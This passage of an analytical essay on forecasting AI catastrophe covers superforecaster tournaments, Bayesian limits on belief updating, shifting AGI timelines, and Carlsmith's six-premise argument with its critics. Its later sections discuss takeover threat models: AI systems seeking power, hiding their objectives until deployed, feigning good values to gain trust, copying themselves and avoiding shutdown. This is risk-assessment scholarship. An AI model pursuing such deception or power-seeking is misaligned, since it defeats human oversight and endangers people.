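| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate when they assume AGI by 2070. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, did not require AI to be the cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. These match the figures in the second row, so assuming AGI may have raised their estimates by less than fourfold, or hardly at all.

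On either reading, the median superforecaster's estimate is at most 1%. Someone who is certain AGI will arrive by 2070, but otherwise agrees with the superforecasters, would still give an estimate well below the experts'. Correcting errors about the speed of progress therefore can't close most of the gap. It might close more if AGI arrives around 2030, since that leaves seventy years before 2100 for something to go wrong instead of thirty, and the superforecasters' own estimate rises to 3% for 2200.

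Superforecasters may have underrated both AI progress on benchmarks and the risk of extinction because they expect the future to resemble the past. If so, their errors on benchmarks should lower confidence in their extinction estimates. This explanation is plausible and fits the climate results, where the same caution made superforecasters more accurate than experts. But it also predicts that people who were less accurate in the short run should have given lower estimates of risk, and the tournament found no such pattern. That test was weak, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and the climate questions would have weakened any such pattern. Comparing risk estimates with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more informative.

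Short-range results also do little to show whether the people most worried about AI are right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that this group made unusually extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. When more and less worried forecasters give a near-term event roughly the same probability, its outcome is little evidence for either view.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI. They each spent between 25 and 100 hours looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. In the median pair, the two sides' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Participants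 could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The benchmark errors therefore do little to undermine the low estimates of extinction risk, mainly because the benchmarks hardly tested them. That is no reason to believe the estimates, and the difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events applies to the 0.38% as much as to the 3%. The superforecasters' poor record on AI weakens the case for adopting their estimate because of their record. It matters much less to someone who adopted the estimate because killing every human, including those in remote places, looks extremely hard, although that argument also weakens as AI becomes more capable.

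The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. If he does, the result will favour the AI experts' view of arrival over the superforecasters' by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought this outcome was more likely.

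## Whether forecasters revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires

Anyone can check whether a forecaster's successive estimates about AGI are consistent with each other, even before the forecast dates pass and the estimates can be scored. Bayes' rule limits how far people can expect their own credences to move. If forecasters regularly break these limits, the percentages they give aren't probabilities in the Bayesian sense.

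### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster is about to learn whether some evidence E has turned up. By the rules of probability, their credence in a hypothesis H today is

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Their credence in H will be P(H | E) if E turns up and P(H | not E) if it doesn't. The right-hand side is therefore the average of tomorrow's possible credences, weighted by how likely each one is, so today's credence must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Repeating the step shows that the same holds for any later credence.

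This also limits large changes. Let p be today's credence and q the chance that it ever grows to k times p. Imagine that the forecaster stops updating at the moment it does. Their final credence is then at least kp with probability q, and at least zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least q × kp. But that expected value has to equal p, which gives

q × kp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

Under Bayes' rule, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 1% can assign at most a 50% chance to ever raising that estimate to 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever raising it to 10%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they can assign at most a 1% chance to ever lowering their risk estimate to 99%.

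A single piece of evidence can't multiply a credence by more than 1/P(E), where P(E) is the prior probability of that evidence, so results that people already expect should hardly change their beliefs. In METR (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that it would not be very informative if AI beat humans on the day-long research tasks in RE-Bench, since many of them already expected that by 2027. Evidence that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would have been more informative to them.

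### Carlsmith on predictable updating

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay on what he called predictable updating. He had noticed that people become much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model comes out. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly and still felt more worried when he tried the latest ones.

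A Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of their next update. People sometimes think this is impossible, because the Bayesian could make the change now instead of waiting. Carlsmith shows why they are wrong with an example about a future model, which he called GPT-6 three years before OpenAI released a model with that name.

| | Probability | Credence in catastrophe afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
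| GPT-6 is "scary smart" | 80% | 50% | up 8 points |
| GPT-6 is not | 20% | 10% | down 32 points |

This person's credence today is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They see an 80% chance of becoming more worried, but their beliefs are consistent because the less likely fall, of 32 points, is four times as large as the 8-point rise.

Carlsmith had in mind a different mistake. Someone thinks about GPT-6 in the abstract and says that their credence in catastrophe would be 20% if it were scary smart and 10% otherwise. They think it is 80% likely to be scary smart, so their credence today is 18%. Then they use the model, feel frightened and raise their credence to 50%. Before the release, they would have agreed that if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, they would sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, since they expected to value it at $20. Now they value the ticket at $50 and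 have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith thought he had made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant AI systems existing by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems arrive. On reflection, he expected that if he saw machines outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implied. He soon more than doubled his estimate, though he should have thought there was less than a 50% chance that he would ever do so.

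The constraint applies only to future changes that a person would endorse. Someone afraid of flying can predict that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because that person will have seen more of it, but he admits this is a judgement call. He also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone whose estimate was far too low should say so and change it, whatever that implies about their earlier reasoning.

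### When steady movement is a warning sign

Evidence tends to move a Bayesian towards the truth. If a hypothesis is false, the expected value of their later credence in it is no higher than their credence today. So someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely should usually predict that they will become less worried over time, as evidence settles their remaining doubts. If they keep getting more worried, either they have seen surprising evidence or their initial credence was too low.

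One exception fits a common view about AI. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, suggested the example to Carlsmith. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill them. They start with an 8% credence that they will die, and there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise it to 10%. So they expect to become more worried about dying, even though they rightly think they probably won't die.

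Much the same is true of someone who expects AGI this century and thinks it would carry a small risk of catastrophe. Each year of rapid progress makes arrival more likely and so raises the overall risk, while evidence that AGI is safe may come only later. But there is a limit to this rise. Seeing no sign can raise the estimate of the person in the boat to at most 10%, so something else must explain an estimate of 50%.

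### Two forecasters' changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have one of the longest public records of changing forecasts. The table gives their median dates for AGI, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. I calculated the April 2026 figures by applying the shift of about a year and a half that the group later reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
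|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates earlier for years, then later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026, most sharply in November after METR's report on Anthropic.

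Bayes' rule constrains a forecaster's credences, not their median date. If a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median is always the same number of years away, so its date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. Kokotajlo's median moved three and a half years later during 2025, and this effect accounts for about one of those years.

Some of the entries also describe different events. The 2070 and 2050 dates are guesses based on the probability Kokotajlo gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which was first 30% and later 40%. The 2030 date he gave in November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. His move from 2050 to 2030 within a year therefore partly reflects a change in the event he was forecasting. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) announced that its forecasts would assume AI develops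 as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who had been allowing for government restrictions would have moved to an earlier date without learning anything new about AI.

In 2021 Lifland roughly shared Karnofsky's view that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised his probability to about 20%, having "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, and his later median of January 2035 implies a probability above 50%. If he started at just over 10%, he should have given himself at most about a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. If he started at 15%, the limit is three in ten. A rise that large was unlikely in either case, but not so unlikely that he must have reasoned badly. He says that in 2021 he had been discounting early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them.

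Not all of the later changes were responses to evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model moved its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, and changed the group's views more than new observations of AI had. Bayes' rule offers little guidance on such changes because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from their beliefs. A forecaster can still allow for errors they haven't found. In April 2025, two versions of the group's model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 because the model might be wrong. The later corrections also moved the forecast toward later dates.

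### What one sequence can prove

A few reversals are quite likely even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI by the end of 2029 falls from 65% to 45% and then rises to 75%, a path loosely like Kokotajlo's. The fall raises their credence that AGI won't arrive by then from 35% to 55%, so it has a probability of at most 35/55, or 64%. The rise has a probability of at most 45/75, or 60%. The whole path could therefore have a probability as high as 38%.

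Many reversals would be harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who starts at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of reaching 30%, and then at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. The probability of making ten such round trips is below 1 in 200.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a general test based on this idea. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a credence, with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian the two are equal on average:

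E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

In Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0256. People who overreact to weak evidence change their beliefs more than their gain in certainty justifies. If a forecaster goes from 65% to 45% to 75%, for example, movement is 0.13 but uncertainty falls by only 0.04. One such sequence proves little, because Bayes' rule requires the two quantities to be equal only on average, so the test needs many sequences.

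Adding more AI forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they all watch the same technology. Todd found that almost every group erred in the same direction over eighteen months. If AI progress happened to be unusually fast, even a thousand forecasters who followed Bayes' rule would all have revised their forecasts in the same direction.

It is more useful to ask what someone expected just before the evidence came in. Mowshowitz asked people who changed their forecasts in November 2026 what they had thought a METR report from inside Anthropic would contain. Suppose someone gave METR a 70% chance of finding a large speed-up, and would put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60% if it did and 20% if it did not. Before the report, they should have put that chance at 48%. If they put it at 25%, they had ignored evidence they expected to see. The AI Futures forecasters have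 a better defence, since their model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Evidence that improbable can justify a very large change, so Mowshowitz's complaint applies instead to the estimate of less than 4%.

### A panel that answered twice

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking its LEAP panel the same question more than once, which avoids shifting definitions. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

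The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The constraint on credences also applies to expected levels, so before the second survey each panellist should have expected no change in their answer on average. The rise is either a response to surprising news or a correction that people could have made earlier. These figures don't show which, but the institute could distinguish the two in future surveys by also asking panellists what they expect to answer next time.

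Individual answers changed much more than the averages. About 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Most of the public evidence from those nine months pointed to faster progress, so drops of that size are hard to explain by it. Some people probably gave a different answer to a vague question on a different day. Similarly, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then moved close to Lifland's after further examination and conceded that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

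The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, their date for advanced AI had been fourteen years later than the experts'. Months of argument in that tournament persuaded hardly anyone, so watching AI improve seems to have done more to bring the groups together.

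### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In the adversarial collaboration that followed the tournament, the institute looked for evidence that could settle the disagreement about risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in relevant fields, worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

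At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

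The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For each crux, they gave the probability of a positive answer and the probability of catastrophe given each answer. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a fairly good crux for each side.

| | Credence now | Chance of a positive answer | Credence if positive | Credence if negative |
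|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Both rows satisfy the expected-credence constraint. For at least half of the participants on each side, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

The two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' beliefs were about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability take up much of the public debate, but learning about them would have done little to change either side's beliefs.

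One of the strongest shared questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations. If there were no such finding, the concerned participants would be reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without becoming dangerous in this way. Yet on average the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair.

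The expected-credence constraint helps to explain why this figure is so small. If both sides think a positive answer equally likely, neither side's credence will change on average, so the average gap between them won't change either. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely a positive answer is. Even then, each side expects the change to come from the other, because no one can expect their own credence to rise or fall on average.

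Two people can expect very different amounts of convergence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a concerned person who puts the risk at 20% sees an 80% chance that dangerous capabilities will be discovered, and would move to 24% if they were and 4% if they weren't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% sees a 10% chance of the discovery, and would move to 1% if it happened and 0.02% if it didn't. The gap between them is now 19.9 percentage points. The concerned person expects it to shrink only to 19.2 points, while the sceptic expects it to shrink to 5.9, because the sceptic thinks the discovery probably won't happen and the concerned person will drop to 4%.

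### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they expected very different things to follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

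The groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when they forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being. A large part of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and they had more confidence in society's response.

These differences arose because sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the history of species, in which the arrival of more intelligent ones, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. The choice of starting point is another instance of the reference class problem, which eight weeks of discussion didn't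 resolve.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

The proof uses the expected-credence constraint. Let C be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob, including the fact that Alice's credence is a and Bob's is b. Whatever private information Alice has, her credence must be a, because C includes that fact. The credence based on C alone is the average of her credences over everything she might privately know, so it must also be a. The same argument for Bob gives b. Alice and Bob have the same prior, so their credences based on C alone must be the same, and a equals b.

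Two Bayesian forecasters, Alice and Bob, would reach agreement by treating each other's opinions as evidence. Suppose both start at 50% and see independent evidence, and then Alice announces 80% and Bob 20%. Alice can work out that Bob's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 against the claim, which cancels her ratio of 4 in favor, and both return to 50%. The probability they agree on can also fall outside the range of their announcements. If both had announced 80%, they would each have moved to 94%.

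Each side in the collaboration knew roughly what the other thought, and they still disagreed. The odds corresponding to 20% are about 200 times those corresponding to 0.12%. If the two sides had shared a prior, one side's private evidence would have had to favour catastrophe about 200 times as strongly as the other's, even after two months of comparing evidence. They far more likely had different priors, as their different starting points suggest, or didn't regard each other as good Bayesians.

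The forecasters did treat some people's opinions as evidence. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks social pressure is a less likely explanation than forecasters inferring that people they trust must have learned something important.

Forecasters who trust each other and share a method can still disagree. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland, who build a model together, publish separate forecasts instead of persuading each other. In August 2026 their median dates for an Automated Coder were still more than two years apart.

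Whether this disagreement is irrational depends on what rationality requires of a prior. For Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition, two people may start from different priors, so they can disagree forever without either making a mistake. Objective Bayesians would conclude that at least one of them had misjudged the evidence, but Aumann's theorem does not show which.

Strong enough evidence could still make the disagreement unimportant. If both sides saw evidence against catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 100, the concerned group's 20% would fall to about 0.25% and the sceptics' 0.12% to about 0.001%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of about 200, but the gap between their probabilities would shrink from about 20 percentage points to about 0.25. None of the questions identified for 2030 was expected to provide evidence nearly that strong.

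## From arrival to catastrophe

The concerned forecasters and the sceptics in that collaboration gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. An estimate of catastrophe must therefore depend mostly on what people expect to happen after powerful AI arrives.

The best-known attempt to estimate this part is Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It considers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives take power from humans. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and can take into account what they would achieve by gaining power over people.

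Carlsmith splits the route into six premises about the period to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
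| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives the third premise only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually encounters, not in every imaginable one. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. A system could hide its objectives only if those objectives favored deployment and nobody caught it. He gives the fourth premise 65% because he expects some developers to be reckless and others to feel pressure to keep up. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less than the defeat of humanity.

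In May 2022, Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10%. He could have reached that figure by raising the probabilities of the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% each and leaving the others unchanged.

### How much depends on arrival

Arrival is the first premise, but it has a limited effect on the result. Even if these systems were certain to exist by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate would rise only to about 8%. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their probabilities, which Carlsmith published with their comments. Three of the reviewers, Kokotajlo and the philosophers Ben Levinstein and David Thorstad, gave nearly the same probability of arrival.

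| | Premise 1 (arrival) | Premise 3 (alignment is much harder) | Premise 5 (disempowerment) | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's estimate of catastrophe is more than three million times Thorstad's. Better forecasts of arrival could not bring them together.

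Much smaller disagreements also add up. In the next table, no probability is more than 15 percentage points from Carlsmith's, but the results differ by a factor of ten.

| Premise | Lower | Carlsmith | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 6 | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| **Product** | **1.5%** | **5.1%** | **15%** |

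A change of ten percentage points matters more when the starting probability is low. Moving the third premise from 30% to 40% raises the product by a third, while moving the second from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

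### The objection that long chains make the risk look too small

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument, from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

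He suspected that the number of steps explained much of the difference. People who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%, so the conclusion of an argument with n steps gets a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses a two-step version, in which AI becomes extremely powerful and, if it does, destroys humanity. Giving each of those steps 50% would result in 25%.

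Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. In his account, quoted by his colleague Max Harms, people don't update enough on the earlier steps when they judge the later ones, leave out other routes to the same outcome, and favour middling probabilities.

In a well-known example recounted by titotal, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the later stages should rise.

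Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a one in four chance that society is bad at handling AI, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% probability. If society is good at it, each step has a probability of about 37%. Before anything happens, every step taken alone has a probability of 50%. The chance of all six is

0.25 × 0.9⁶ + 0.75 × 0.37⁶ ≈ 13%

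which is about eight times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six halves. By the time five steps have happened, society is almost certainly bad at handling AI, and the sixth step has a probability of 88%. Someone who still says 50% at that point has made the error Yudkowsky describes.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many separate things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thought that the difficulty of alignment had little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond, so no single cause could link all his premises. This is a good reply to the general charge, but he also said he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be one that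 can't stop it.

Carlsmith accepted that the product of his six probabilities was a lower bound for the kind of catastrophe he was studying. For example, a developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo evidently thought they mattered much more, since his own six probabilities multiply to 44% and his overall estimate was 65%. Carlsmith's figure also excludes catastrophes that people cause by misusing an AI system that does what they ask.

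The same method can make survival look unlikely. Soares imagined an argument that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three hold, which is the complaint about omitted routes applied to survival instead of catastrophe. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland also thought that asking how catastrophe might happen, instead of how humanity might reach lasting safety, could bias people towards low estimates of the risk.

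A survey by the health economist Alex Bates, reported in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives some idea of the size of the bias. Bates asked 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, to assume that AGI had already been invented and give probabilities for steps based on Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, about a fifth lower than the average answer to a direct question, 23.2%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the breakdown lowered the estimate by about a quarter, from 39.1% to 29.6%. These reductions are far smaller than Soares feared, although people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may try to make their answers agree.

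### The objection that the premises lack support

Other critics think Carlsmith's estimate is too high. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, thought it might be easy in practice to train AI systems not to seek power, and put the risk at 0.4%. Thorstad (2026) has since developed this objection in more detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend on an idea called instrumental convergence, which is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

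- Power would help many kinds of agent to achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of agent are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the support is for the first. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system would disempower humanity for the sake of its other goals only if it cared very little about such things.

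Showing that AI systems are misaligned to some degree isn't enough either. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Researchers have found more serious failures. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system and that language models understand human values much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also examines theorems about power-seeking and concludes that they don't establish the third claim.

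Thorstad is right that this step needs more support than it usually gets. But the conversation with GPT-4o is poor evidence about what a powerful system would do. Both a system with good values and a dangerous one that wanted people's trust would give that answer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

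His third claim is also broader than Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, a few bad ones would satisfy that premise. But those few would face opposition from people and from all the well-behaved systems, which makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy.

Finally, a premise without good support can still have a substantial probability. Thorstad's criticisms are a reason to give the third premise less than the 95% Soares gave it in his shorter version. But they don't justify giving it 0.1%, as Thorstad did in his review, instead of 10%. A probability that low needs positive evidence that alignment will be easy.

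Carlsmith also had two general doubts about his own argument. It described "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were usually wrong. Also, most of the people who discussed it with him did so because they already worried about AI.

### The mean and the median of an uncertain product

Bates mainly wanted to show what happens when people are very unsure about every step. He combined the survey answers into many simulated forecasts, and the risk was below 3% in more than half of them. His headline figure for the risk was 1.6%, less than a tenth of what he got by multiplying the average answers.

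A case with two steps shows why most of the results are low. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and someone thinks these equally likely and independent. There are four equally likely results:

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

One low number is enough to make the product low, so three of the four results are below 10%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25% because the single high result pulls it up. Multiplying the two average probabilities, 50% and 50%, also gives 25%. When the steps are independent, uncertainty about their probabilities lowers the median of the product but doesn't change the mean.

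Bates summarised his simulations with neither of these. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by multiplying n sets of odds and taking the nth root:

(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

In the two-step case, this gives about 13%. Critics objected that nobody should bet at that probability. If the four results are equally likely and the person doesn't know which is correct, the ordinary rules of probability give a 25% chance that both steps happen.

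One critic described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The average chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, and someone who used that figure would refuse the bet. When the critic took the ordinary mean of Bates's simulations, the risk was 9.65% instead of 1.6%, which is still only about half of the 18.7% from the survey. If the steps are independent, uncertainty alone can't explain the remaining gap, so it presumably comes from how Bates turned the answers into distributions.

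The geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine the opinions of several equally good forecasters, and Bates defended it partly on those grounds. But his simulations combine one person's answer about one step with someone else's answer about another, so many of the results are forecasts that nobody holds. The simulations also lose the correlation between a person's answers, such as when someone is pessimistic about every step.

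Bates cared more about the shape of the distribution than about any average, and this part of his argument still holds. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, it is worth spending money to find out which. He thought researchers should pay less attention to when AI will arrive and more to whether alignment will be easy.

### What a panel expects if progress is rapid

The LEAP panel answered questions about catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

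| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios resemble those in the survey of economists. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and at least as good as the best humans in the rapid one. Experts on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

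Suppose someone accepts these figures for the two scenarios, ignores any scenario in between, and gives rapid progress a 60% chance. Their estimated risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8%. If new evidence sharply raises the chance of rapid progress, to 90%, the estimated risk rises by about a third, to 9.2%.

The 10% is not an estimate of extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people today would kill about 800 million and leave more than seven billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought AI was a quarter as likely to cause extinction as to cause a catastrophe of this size, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. The new panel's members might give different ratios if asked.

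The panel's estimate also isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe. Humanity could lose 800 million people and still recover, with its long-term potential intact. AI systems could also take permanent control without killing many people, perhaps by becoming rich and influential through ordinary business, which Carlsmith considers possible. His estimate would include that outcome, unlike the panel's.

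### Evidence that could change the estimates

Progress on capabilities mostly affects Carlsmith's first premise. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration most wanted evidence about alignment and power-seeking, which bears on the later premises, where a change of opinion could have a larger effect.

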